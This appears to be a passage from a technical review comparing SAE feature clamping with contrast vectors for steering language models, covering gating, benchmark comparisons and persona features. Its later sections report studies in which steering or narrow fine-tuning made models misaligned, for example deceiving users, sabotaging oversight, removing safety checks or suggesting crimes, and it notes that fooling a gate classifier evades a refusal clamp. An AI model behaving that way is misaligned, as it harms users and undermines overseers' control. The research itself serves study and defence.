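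The table shows how often answers to the three unrelated prompts contained "consciousness", "reality", "existence" or "philosophy".

| Intervention | Activation's length | Cosine with original | Answers with a philosophy word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00× | 1.00 | 2.8% |
| Philosophy feature, +500 | 1.18× | 0.86 | 0% |
| Philosophy feature, +1000 | 1.58× | 0.65 | 55.6% |
| All three features, +500 each | 1.56× | 0.68 | 88.9% |
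| All three features, +1000 each | 2.56× | 0.45 | 2.8% |

Going from 2.8% to 88.9% is dramatic, but the joint push is much larger than the setting of +500 suggests. Adding three unit vectors gives a vector whose squared length is three plus twice the sum of their dot products:

3 + 2 × (−0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110) ≈ 3.66

The square root is 1.91, so the joint push has a length of about 956. The fair comparison is with one feature at +1000, which put philosophy words in 55.6% of the answers. Using three features still had more effect, but much of the increase came from the larger push. The activation turned by about 47 degrees.

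The model's recipes were also degraded at the setting that produced the 88.9%. Vocabulary variety fell to 35% of normal, and none of the answers passed the check for intact text. The usual automatic check for repetition, which looks for the same word many times in a row, flagged none of them. At +1000 each, philosophy words became rare again because the text had broken down completely.

Adding a feature can also change unrelated answers without ruining them. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a single feature for AI capabilities put related vocabulary into 50% to 80% of answers to the same three unrelated prompts, but the answers still used a normal variety of words.

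The damage depends on the direction as well as the size of the change. On the unrelated prompts in Llama, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the AI-capabilities feature and, separately, random directions at the same strength. Vocabulary variety fell to 27% of normal with the feature but only to 90% with the random directions. In Qwen, subtracting the philosophy feature and subtracting random directions both reduced variety to 65%. Later layers presumably respond more to directions the model uses. Lee and Heimersheim's finding that realistic changes to an activation are more disruptive than random ones is consistent with this.

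Overly large interventions are mainly a problem when clamping features to fixed values, since people often set these several times above the feature's natural maximum. Adding a large multiple of a contrast vector carries the same risk and can also make the output less coherent. Setting a floor at the 25th percentile of normal projections avoids most of this damage, which is consistent with the nearly unchanged benchmark scores under activation capping.

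### Features that change the wrong opinion

Published five months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, again in Claude 3 Sonnet. It describes the method as adding a constant amount along each feature's direction, but for details it refers to Templeton and colleagues, who used a clamp.

The researchers tried strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, none of the 29 features had much effect on MMLU accuracy. Outside that range, accuracy dropped sharply. Results were similar on PubMedQA, a test on medical research. The researchers called the range from −5 to 5 a "sweet spot" and were surprised that all the features shared it.

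Even within that range, features changed answers on subjects other than their own. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 somewhat surprisingly raised the model's gender-bias score by 10%, and it also raised the age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, over five times the 3.9% change from a feature about immigration.

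None of these changes showed up in MMLU scores, so a stable score on a general benchmark is weak evidence that an intervention has no off-target effects. The same caution applies to activation capping, which Lu and colleagues tested on four benchmarks that don't measure political opinions or social bias.

Clamping an abortion feature could change answers about immigration in at least two ways. The feature's direction may overlap with one for immigration, so that clamping it shifts both. Or the anti-abortion stance may lead later layers to represent the speaker as conservative and produce other opinions that such a speaker would probably hold. Anthropic suggests that the underlying concepts are correlated but doesn't separate these explanations. One could test them by clamping the feature, removing the part of the change it adds that overlaps with the immigration direction, and checking whether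 the immigration answers still change.

A small piece of evidence supports the second explanation. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic tried to influence the same opinions with instructions in the prompt and found off-target effects comparable to those from clamping features. A prompt doesn't push along any decoder direction, so some of the association probably comes from the model rather than the SAE. If so, neither a cleaner dictionary nor a switch to a contrast vector will remove that part.

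I still expect overlap to be worse for contrast vectors on average, because they include every difference between the two sets of example texts. A feature contains fewer unrelated concepts, but people often compensate by steering with it much more strongly, which amplifies any remaining overlap. The evaluation didn't test contrast vectors, so it doesn't show which problem is bigger.

Broad effects can also be useful. Clamping a feature for considering multiple perspectives tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories measured, including a 17% reduction for age, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. Someone who wanted to change only the age score would call the other eight reductions off-target effects.

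### Later layers don't respond in proportion

Doubling a clamp's push moves the activation twice as far, but the model's text doesn't change in proportion, because later layers contain thresholds and attention patterns that can switch from one behaviour to another.

In the steering-grids experiment on Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active when the model said it was an AI and compared itself with humans. Subtracting 200 units of its direction reduced the share of answers with such disclaimers from 97% to 61%. It also raised the share in which the model spoke as "we" from 6% to 100%, with almost no loss of vocabulary variety. Measuring only the disclaimers would have shown a partial success and missed the new persona.

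Something similar happened with Qwen when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen *added* 500 units of its disclaimer feature. Disclaimers fell from 87.5% to 34.4%, and the model started to describe itself as deep in contemplation. Only 12 of those 96 answers were intact, so the Gemma result is more convincing. We can't tell from a feature's label what a large push along it will do, and testing one strength isn't enough.

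Later layers may also hide an intervention's effect by compensating for it. Subtracting 500 units of the philosophy feature alone left the model's recipes and instructions intact. Subtracting all three features at that setting sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but filled with invented codes, and one answer began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that the model can rely on the other two features when one is missing.

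The evidence for compensation is mixed, because the joint push was again nearly twice as long as the single-feature push. With the sizes roughly matched, the codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers when the three features were subtracted together and in 1 of 90 when only the philosophy feature was. In Llama, however, one feature did about as much damage as three at matched sizes. Subtracting other sets of three features from Qwen never produced the codes, but it caused other kinds of breakdown.

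A strong feature clamp probably makes later layers react less predictably than a cap does, because it gives them an input unlike anything they received in training. But the rest of the model can counteract a clamp at one layer more easily than a cap that acts at several layers in turn.

### Leaving most tokens alone

A clamp that is always on changes many tokens where the trait is irrelevant. Anthropic steered the user's question as well as the model's answer, so the model may have been misreading some questions rather than changing its opinions. Fixed clamps on features are more prone to this problem than floors on projections because they change nearly every token.

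The obvious remedy is to intervene only when some condition, called a gate, is met. In the Phi-3 Mini experiment, the researchers tried using a separate classifier as the gate. When it classified a prompt as harmful, they clamped the refusal feature to 12. Otherwise, they ran the model without clamping.

| | No clamp | Always clamped | Clamped if prompt flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58.3% | 96.0% | 85.9% |
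| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 68.4% | 9.1% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 36.0% | 66.2% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 35.6% | 84.7% |

Both clamped versions used the same feature and strength, so the improvement came entirely from the gate. Benchmark scores recovered because the classifier left most of the benchmark questions to the unclamped model. The feature itself is no cleaner than before, and flagged prompts still go to the damaged model. An attacker who fools the classifier also avoids the clamp.

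The researchers also tried multiplying the feature's existing value instead of setting a fixed one. This is simpler than using a separate gate, because a value of zero stays at zero, but it worked badly. On XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, multiplying by 250 raised refusals of the harmless requests from 22% to 56% without increasing refusals of the harmful ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell to 44%. The feature was evidently weakly active on those questions, and multiplication made the weak activations large.

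*Right Token, Right Time* tests gates that select which tokens to steer. Each gate was limited to a share of the tokens, such as half, and added the same direction at the same strength to every token it selected. One gate selected tokens at random. Another computed the dot product of each token's activation with the desired direction and steered the tokens with the lowest values.

A third gate also kept track of recent tokens. It steered each token with this probability, limited to between 0 and 1:

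p = p₀ + 1.0 × e + 0.2 × ē

Here e is how far the current token falls short of a target score, ē is a running average of e over roughly the last five tokens, and p₀ is a constant chosen to meet the budget. A reply that keeps drifting from the target therefore gets more steering than one with a single low-scoring token.

The table shows the results of steering Gemma 2 2B away from toxic language while it followed ordinary instructions. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is, and lower values usually mean more fluent writing. The last two columns show how often two AI judges preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one.

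| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Preferred by GPT-5 mini | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% | 44.9% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| Half, lowest-scoring | 24.5 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| Half, with memory | 23.9 | 56.2% | 55.6% |

Steering fewer tokens helped, and choosing the right tokens to steer helped more. Every row uses the same direction and strength, so the differences come from the gate, not from the SAE features used to build the direction. Weaker steering doesn't explain the better gates' results. In separate tests that made models write fearful or sad text, the gate with memory got 89% to 92% of the full effect while steering about half of the tokens. At the smallest token budgets, the two informed gates had two to three times the effect of choosing tokens at random.

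Steering every token nearly doubled perplexity, even though the experiment also rescaled each steered activation to its original length. Rescaling restores the activation's length but not its direction, so the model's existing content remains weaker relative to the steering vector.

This kind of gate selects tokens that are far from the target, whether or not the target matters there. For toxicity, the lowest-scoring tokens are the most toxic ones, so the gate acts in the right places. But if the goal is a warmer model, the digits in a calculation may score low for warmth, and either this gate or a floor would then steer them even though warmth has no bearing on the sum.

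A gate that detects the relevant behaviour avoids this. In *Sieve*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) addressed a practical coding problem: a company wanted a language model to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to find bugs, without using regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. According to Marks, in *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the company had already tried better prompts and asking a second model to rewrite the code. Karvonen, Pai and colleagues used SAE features both to detect regular expressions and to steer the model away from them. Their work was a demonstration and hadn't gone into production.

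The SAE features did better than directions found by training on labelled examples. Marks thinks this was partly because good data isolating the use of regular expressions was hard to collect. That could make a trained direction worse at detecting them, worse at preventing them, or both. The features did both jobs, so we can't tell from their overall advantage how much came from the gate and how much from the steering direction. To find out, one could keep the SAE's gate and replace only the steering direction.

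Regular expressions are also unusually easy to gate, because they occupy a few recognisable stretches of code. Flattery can be a single compliment, but also the tone of a whole reply or a criticism that the model left out, and a gate couldn't detect the missing criticism at any token.

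## Which steers better in direct comparisons?

In direct comparisons, contrast vectors have usually steered better than SAE features, although choosing the features more carefully removes much of the difference. Nearly all of these tests add a multiple of each direction rather than clamping it, so they are better evidence about the directions themselves than about the effects of clamping them.

### The AxBench results

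The largest comparison is AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025. It covers two layers in each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer taken from the published labels of SAE features. Each method must make the model include a concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. An answer's score is the harmonic mean of its grades for concept, instruction and fluency, the same three grades that Louapre borrowed for the Eiffel Tower. For each concept, AxBench uses half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to test it.

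| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Contrast vector, added | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, added | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, floor | 0.090 |
| SAE feature, fixed clamp | 0.088 |

As with the Eiffel Tower, the averages are so low that at least 76% of the answers steered with a contrast vector, and at least 91% of those steered with the fixed clamp, must have scored zero on at least one criterion. All four steering methods fail most of the time, but the contrast vector fails somewhat less often than the others.

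Most of the contrast vector's lead over the added feature comes from the earlier of the two layers in each model. At that layer, the vector scored 0.297 against the feature's 0.177 in the 2B model, and 0.322 against 0.191 in the 9B model. The gap is much smaller at the later layer, with scores of 0.178 against 0.151 in the 2B model and 0.158 against 0.140 in the 9B model.

Taking the concepts from SAE labels ensures that every concept has a feature, but this doesn't necessarily favour the SAE. The labels describe the texts that activate a feature, which may have little to do with what the feature makes the model write. The contrast vectors came from example texts generated for each concept, so they were very unlikely to point at the wrong subject.

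Both methods score well below the best single-direction steering. Wu and colleagues also trained directions specifically to steer, and their first method, ReFT-r1, averaged 0.543. A later one, RePS, reached 0.720. HyperSteer, which trains a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept, has results for only two of the four model-and-layer combinations. It averaged 0.917 on those two, compared with 0.903 for prompting. An ordinary contrast vector is easy to make, but it scores low partly because it isn't optimised for steering.

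### A puzzling test of clamping

Wu and colleagues added the contrast vectors instead of clamping them, so AxBench doesn't compare the two kinds of clamping. It does compare different steering rules for the same SAE feature, and those results are hard to explain.

On AxBench, the clamp scored about half as much as addition, even with the strength tuned for each rule. This is unexpected because most of its instructions have nothing to do with the concept, so the feature should be inactive, and the clamp equivalent to addition, at least until the steered model starts writing about the concept. The floor and the fixed clamp did score almost the same, as expected from the algebra.

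Small and large clamp values also had much the same effect, which is odd because a small clamp on an inactive feature should barely change the answer and a very large one should produce gibberish. Clamping also improved markedly from the 2B model to the 9B model, while additive steering scored about the same on both (0.164 and 0.166). The equation Wu and colleagues give for the clamp omits the encoder's activation function, so it's unclear from the paper exactly what the code computed. The score of 0.088 is therefore weak evidence that clamping a feature is worse than adding it.

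Louapre found the opposite, that clamping beat addition, but tested one hand-picked feature in one model, whereas AxBench tested hundreds of automatically labelled features. Both results could therefore be right. Louapre's is easier to reconcile with the formulas.

As of 2026, no published study appears to have applied the same floor to both an SAE feature and a contrast vector, which would be a fairer test.

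### Features that detect and features that act

One reply to AxBench is that it steered with the wrong features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that there are better ways to find effective features than the usual practice of ranking features by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour and taking the top few.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe (a classifier trained on labelled examples) tend to steer about as well as the probe. Labelled data can therefore help to choose a feature, even though training the SAE doesn't need any.

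*SAEs Are Good for Steering* offers a test that needs no labelled data. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to choose its next word gives the 20 tokens the feature most directly promotes. The researchers then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", strongly amplify the feature, and find which of those tokens now ranks highest. The output score is roughly the increase in that token's probability, reduced if the token still ranks low. One run of the model is enough, and the test takes about six seconds per feature.

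One feature in Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary", and its token list consists of versions of "primary", but its output score is almost zero. Steering strongly with it makes the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature represents the word the model has just read, and later layers use it to predict the next one. By contrast, a "hair" feature with an output score of 0.81 makes the model write about hair in normal sentences.

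The first kind of feature is common in the first half of the model's layers, and the second kind is common in the last third. Features in the middle layers tend to score low on both measures. They can still be useful, since Templeton and colleagues found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in a middle layer of another model. The output score measures only a feature's effect on the next token, and a middle-layer feature may act less directly.

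The table shows the effect of discarding features with low output scores on AxBench's concepts in Gemma 2 9B.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues scored them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Contrast vector, as Wu and colleagues scored it | 0.322 | 0.158 |

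*SAEs Are Good for Steering* describes this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of the increase appears in the rerun before any filtering. The rerun used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a different sample of instructions. At layer 31, the rerun alone accounts for three quarters of the increase.

The rerun also averaged each grade over a concept's answers before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's method gives both answers 0, so the average is 0. The rerun's method averages the grades to 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2. The rerun's method can never give a lower score than AxBench's, so the filtered features' lead over the contrast vector is not reliable.

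The filter also discards concepts whose features fail it, while the contrast vector's average includes every concept. Someone who needs a particular concept may find that its feature was rejected. Still, the filtered and unfiltered reruns used the same judge and scoring method, and filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. This is good evidence that poor feature selection had lowered the SAEs' scores. The paper's formula adds to the feature instead of clamping it and doesn't restore the reconstruction error, so restoring the error might improve the scores further.

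### Clamping better-labelled features

Jørgensen and Hansen come closest to testing the feature clamp fairly. They used a fixed clamp, kept the reconstruction error, and replaced the automatic labels with human-written ones.

The labels came from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions. For each feature, the researchers calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well a high share predicted each tag. A feature that is often active in posts tagged "baseball", and rarely in others, gets the label "baseball". They dropped rare tags and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches. They clamped each feature in Gemma 2 9B at values from 100 to 575 and chose the best value for each by cross-validation, so they never tested a value on the answers used to choose it.

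On several forums, the clamped features scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, roughly 0.6, but not as well as prompting. Matching LoRA is impressive because LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights, while clamping a feature only holds one number fixed.

However, the LoRA figures come from AxBench's own concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't train LoRA on theirs. Tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many automatic labels, and prompting also scored higher with the tags, which suggests that these concepts are easier for any method. The tags also seem more accurate. With the automatic labels, clamping was far behind prompting at getting the concept into the answer, but with the tags that gap mostly closed. Clamping's remaining disadvantage was largely that its answers were less fluent and followed the instruction less closely.

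The improvement is more likely due to better features and easier labels than to the clamping rule. When the researchers took 100 random features with their automatic labels, the scores were low and close to those in AxBench. AxBench chose a strength for each concept, contrary to Jørgensen and Hansen's suggestion that it suffered from using one strength for every feature.

Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference. This conflicts less with *SAEs Are Good for Steering* than it seems to, because the cutoff was a lenient 0.001, which produced only small gains there too. Features that matched a human tag well usually steered towards it even without the filter, which surprised the researchers.

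Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well using the same approach with the available SAEs. Even for Gemma, they call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for checking what a feature means than for running a product. In one example, they clamped a feature for alcohol, and the model correctly translated "good evening" into French but then advised the user to drink responsibly. In another, they clamped a feature for China, and the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing.

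The judge also makes mistakes. When a feature for ornithology was used for steering, one answer described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird" that grew up among finches, but the judge scored it zero on whether it included the concept. In a small trial, Danish students tended to grade some answers more generously than the judge did, though there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

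### Building a vector from its effects

If a feature's decoder direction doesn't reliably produce its concept, one can look for a direction that does. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) uses the SAE to measure how steering changes the text, rather than to do the steering.

They add a vector to the residual stream, let the model write, and run the finished text back through the model and the SAE. The change in each feature's average activation shows what the vector made the model write about. For example, one feature is active on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its direction makes the model write the digits of years, because a year usually follows the month.

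Chalnev and colleagues repeated this for 50,000 vectors and fitted a linear formula that predicts the effects y of any vector x:

y = xM + b

Column j of the matrix M, written M_j, shows which directions increase feature j in the finished text. The constant b captures changes that happen whichever vector they add. The targeted vector for feature j is then:

s = M_j / ‖M_j‖ − Mb / ‖Mb‖

The first term pushes towards the wanted feature, and the second pushes against the changes that steering tends to cause in general.

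The experiment compared the targeted vectors with contrast vectors and plain decoder directions on nine subjects, including weddings, London and anger. All three methods used addition. A language model graded each text for relevance to the subject and coherence. The score is the product of the two grades, on a scale from 0 to 1, at whichever steering strength worked best.

| Average over nine subjects | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
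|---|---|---|
| Contrast vector | 0.217 | 0.253 |
| SAE feature's decoder direction | 0.129 | 0.218 |
| Targeted vector | 0.360 | 0.338 |

Contrast vectors beat decoder directions on seven of the nine subjects in the smaller model but on only four in the larger one. Targeted vectors scored highest on average in both models. In the smaller model, the decoder direction for London scored 0.006 and never produced a mention of the city at any steering strength. The targeted vector scored 0.538.

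Part of that advantage may be an artefact of the grading. Steering with only the second term of the formula, which has no subject, raised the coherence grade from about 0.64 to 0.72. It also filled the text with proper nouns, which Chalnev and colleagues suspect may have raised the grade. But the effect is too small to explain the result for London.

This is a problem for feature clamps because they always move the activation along the feature's decoder direction. If that direction produces years instead of months, choosing a better target or using a floor won't fix it. One could instead use the encoder to determine when to intervene and a targeted vector to steer, although Chalnev and colleagues tested only adding vectors at every token.

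### Scoring topics rather than character

AxBench's judge checks whether a concept is clearly present in the text. This works for a topic such as baseball, but a personality trait can shape an answer without being mentioned. A model steered towards honesty could get full marks for lecturing the user about honesty and zero for plainly admitting a mistake. The output score has a similar bias because it depends on a few particular words, and no short list of words can identify a diplomatic answer.

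The tests also favor methods that visibly change the reply. Activation capping is meant to leave a reply alone when the model is already in character, and an unchanged reply scores zero on whether it includes the concept, so a cap could work perfectly and still score close to zero. Wu and colleagues have since added tests of suppressing a concept, which are closer to what a cap does.

The scores also mostly don't measure off-target effects. In the AxBench wording that *SAEs Are Good for Steering* reproduces, the instruction grade depends only on whether the answer is on the right topic, and the judge is told to ignore how informative it is. A fluent solution to a mathematics problem could get full marks with the wrong answer, so a clamp that ruined the model's arithmetic might not lower its score.

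Of the nine subjects that Chalnev and colleagues tested, anger and praise come closest to character traits. In both models, the contrast vector did better for anger and the SAE feature did better for praise. The models had no chat training, so they had no assistant character to drift from, and the texts were only 32 tokens long. AxBench uses chat models, but it grades single replies, whereas persona drift develops over a conversation.

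## How is a persona trait spread over SAE features?

Clamping a trait with an SAE first requires finding the features that represent it. The Golden Gate Bridge had its own feature, but a trait such as flattery or malice may be split among dozens, each covering one aspect of it. Clamping one of them would then change only part of the trait.

### How close does any feature come to a persona vector?

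*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced contrast vectors for single character traits. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used the same method in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* to calculate vectors for sycophancy, evil and hallucination (making things up) in Llama 3.1 8B. They then compared each vector with all 131,072 feature directions in a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one shared dictionary for two models.

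| Trait | Cosine with the closest feature | Share of the vector's squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.380 | 14% |
| Evil | 0.354 | 13% |
| Hallucination | 0.259 | 7% |

The last column is the square of the cosine. These matches are much better than chance, since the closest of 131,072 random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.07. But no single feature comes close to representing the whole trait.

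Raising the projection onto the sycophancy vector by one unit takes a move of one unit along the vector itself. Along the closest feature, which has a cosine similarity of 0.38 with the vector, it takes 1 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 2.6 units, and this also moves the activation about 2.4 units at a right angle to the vector. For hallucination, the same increase takes a move of about 3.9 units along the closest feature.

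Movement at a right angle to a persona vector isn't necessarily a side effect, because the vector defines its trait imperfectly. The evil vector's closest features respond to sadistic violence, manipulation and attempts to get past a model's safety training, which all seem to fit the trait. The hallucination vector's closest features respond to formal writing, corporate or legal language, and numbered lists. A formal tone may make an invented answer more convincing, but it isn't hallucination. A feature for theatrical, philosophical prose is also among the ten closest to both vectors.

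A group of features reproduces a persona trait much better than a single feature does. Jiralerspong and Bricken took the features closest to each Llama vector, found their counterparts in Qwen3 8B, and averaged those, giving closer features more weight. Steering Qwen with the rebuilt sycophancy vector produced flattery much like Llama's. The hallucination vector made both models invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector transferred less exactly: Llama became nihilistic, while Qwen became manipulative. These are sample answers rather than measured rates, but they suggest that a modest number of features can produce a recognisable trait.

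*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) breaks down five steering vectors, for traits that matter when a model works as an agent, into features from a dictionary of 16,384.

| Trait | Features for 50% of squared length | Features for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 48 | 228 |
| Deference | 70 | 340 |
| Persistence | 77 | 339 |
| Risk calibration | 83 | 403 |
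| Tool use | 113 | 462 |

If the features didn't overlap, keeping enough of them to account for 50% of the full vector's squared norm would give a direction with a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to that vector. Forty-eight features are a small part of the dictionary, but still a lot to label, check and clamp.

The five vectors are almost perpendicular to one another (the largest cosine between any two is 0.086), but steering with them shifted one shared behaviour, which the paper calls agency. Overlap between the vectors can't explain much of this, so the later layers must be producing similar behaviour from different vectors. Steering along a narrow, well-separated direction may therefore still change the model's character broadly.

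### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) started from a change in behaviour and looked for the features behind it. Emergent misalignment is an effect of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. A model fine-tuned on bad answers about one narrow subject can become malicious on others. After fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make quick money with suggestions such as robbing a bank.

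The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the model underlying GPT-4o. They ran 44 open-ended prompts through GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions of it, then ranked the features by how much higher their average activation was in the misaligned versions. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, adding the feature's direction at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they tried a range of strengths and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

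The feature with the strongest effect ranked only tenth in the original list, so nine features whose activation had risen more had less effect. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary documents, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious people, including a fighter pilot boasting about shooting at civilians. In chats, it activates on persona-based jailbreaks. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, wishing for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

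Many of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction, and the features changed the model in different ways. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it less accurate, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. A feature for sarcasm in fiction had the strongest effect on how often the answers were absurd. Wang and colleagues also measured the mix of bad behaviours in each fine-tuned model, and no model's mix matched the mix produced by any one feature.

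The training data also affected which features became more active. Obviously wrong advice made the sarcasm features more active, while subtly wrong advice did the same for an understatement feature. This helps explain why subtracting the toxic persona feature worked better on some misaligned models than on others. According to OpenAI's research summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

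Clamping the toxic persona feature alone would probably miss some forms of dishonesty. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but it was more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight. Wang and colleagues looked for features behind these behaviours and found one for deception and another for descriptions of crimes. Adding either to GPT-4o made it more likely to confidently answer questions that needed tools it didn't have, remove safety checks, and invent facts about recent events. Adding the toxic persona feature increased only the last two behaviours.

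The 10% allowance for incoherent answers also matters, because steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent or cut them short. For this reason, OpenAI calls steering with a single vector a "blunt instrument" in a footnote, whereas fine-tuning can change a model more subtly.

### Adding the assistant back

Training on bad advice also lowers the activations of some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, examined the 1,000 features whose activations fell most and found several that could realign the misaligned models when added back. Many relate to answering questions or giving advice.

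The feature that fell most, numbered −1, also restored alignment best. Adding it at 0.4 times the median activation length brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with fewer than 1% of answers incoherent. The other realigning features all increased incoherence. The post reports no scores for mathematics or general knowledge, so it is unclear whether the restored models were as capable as before.

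OpenAI called this the "assistant persona" feature based on several observations. It is the most active feature on the last token of the marker that opens an assistant's reply. Adding it produces clear, practical advice, and subtracting it produces whimsical, abstract writing. That resembles what Lu and colleagues found at the two ends of the Assistant Axis, although OpenAI didn't compare the directions. If they are similar, a large dictionary may sometimes contain a single feature for much of a character, as well as features for its parts.

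Subtracting a helpful feature doesn't always have the opposite effect to adding it. Subtracting many of the best realigning features did little to misalign the original model. OpenAI therefore treats these features as protective, whereas the misaligned persona features can both misalign and realign a model. A feature that is useful to clamp at a minimum value may therefore reveal little about what caused the problem.

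### Do single features work in other models?

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this work on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They picked 126 features whose descriptions seemed relevant, such as manipulation or jailbreaks, from those that shifted most during misaligned training. Adding these one at a time caused misalignment for 25 of them. For each model, the table shows the highest misalignment rate from adding a feature with no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and the highest rate from fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice.

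| Model | Strongest feature | Misaligned when steered | Misaligned after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Rules for how each gender should behave | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

In the two Gemma models, a single feature caused more coherent misalignment than retraining did. The figures are somewhat inflated, because they are the best results from many features and strengths on a test with only eight questions, each asked 30 times. But chance alone can't explain them, because features picked at random from the same pool almost never caused coherent misalignment.

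A feature that produces a high rate of misaligned answers may capture only part of the trait. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced quite different answers to the same prompt. One made the model say it wanted the world to worship it, another made it lecture about gender roles, and the third made it write like someone rousing a crowd. The judge counted all three answers as misaligned, so a single misalignment score doesn't distinguish between the different characters these features produce.

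Vetter and colleagues also tried to repair the misaligned models. Subtracting a feature that could cause misalignment sometimes worked, but the strongest causes in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair those models across the three subjects. Adding features that misaligned training had suppressed often worked well. These are the results for the models trained on bad medical advice:

| Model | Feature added | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
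|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims about its role as an assistant | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

The Gemma result is the most surprising, since polite hedging is only a small part of being a good assistant. Perhaps a model that has started answering in a careful tone is much less likely to continue with a plan for world domination. If so, this would be another case where steering one aspect of a character also changes others, through the later layers or the text already written.

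### The assistant in pieces

*Many Are My Names* looks for the features that make up the assistant. The experiment used Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and 42,500 prompts. Some prompts had the model answer as its default self, others had it play a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy, and the rest asked for stories.

The researchers looked at SAE features on the tokens between the user's turn and the reply, and on the words "you" and "I". They dropped features that were rarely active, about equally common in all settings, or dependent on the exact wording of the instruction. They then steered with the remaining features and kept those with a consistent effect.

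| | Layer 9 | Layer 17 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active at these tokens | 11,755 | 31,357 | 26,364 |
| Left after filtering | 108 | 225 | 196 |
| Bring back the assistant | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The steering used to select these features added each feature's direction at plus or minus twice the feature's highest activation, so the results are better evidence of what each direction does than of what a floor or ceiling would do.

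The 15 features in the last row each bring back a different part of the assistant persona. At layer 9, one makes the model discuss how a character should be played instead of playing it. Another makes characters describe themselves as artificial, and a third makes them keep offering help. Layer 17 has features for comforting the user and for asking whether they have any questions. Layer 22 has only two features, both narrow, one for having a task to process and one for being Gemma, a language model from Google. None of the 50 random directions tested at each layer brought back the assistant.

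These features are also active in other characters. The one for validating the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of prompts for the default character and for every role, including the dog. The researchers conclude that role-played characters keep much of the assistant persona, while characters in stories mostly don't. Suppressing the validation feature would therefore also change the model's manner in role-play.

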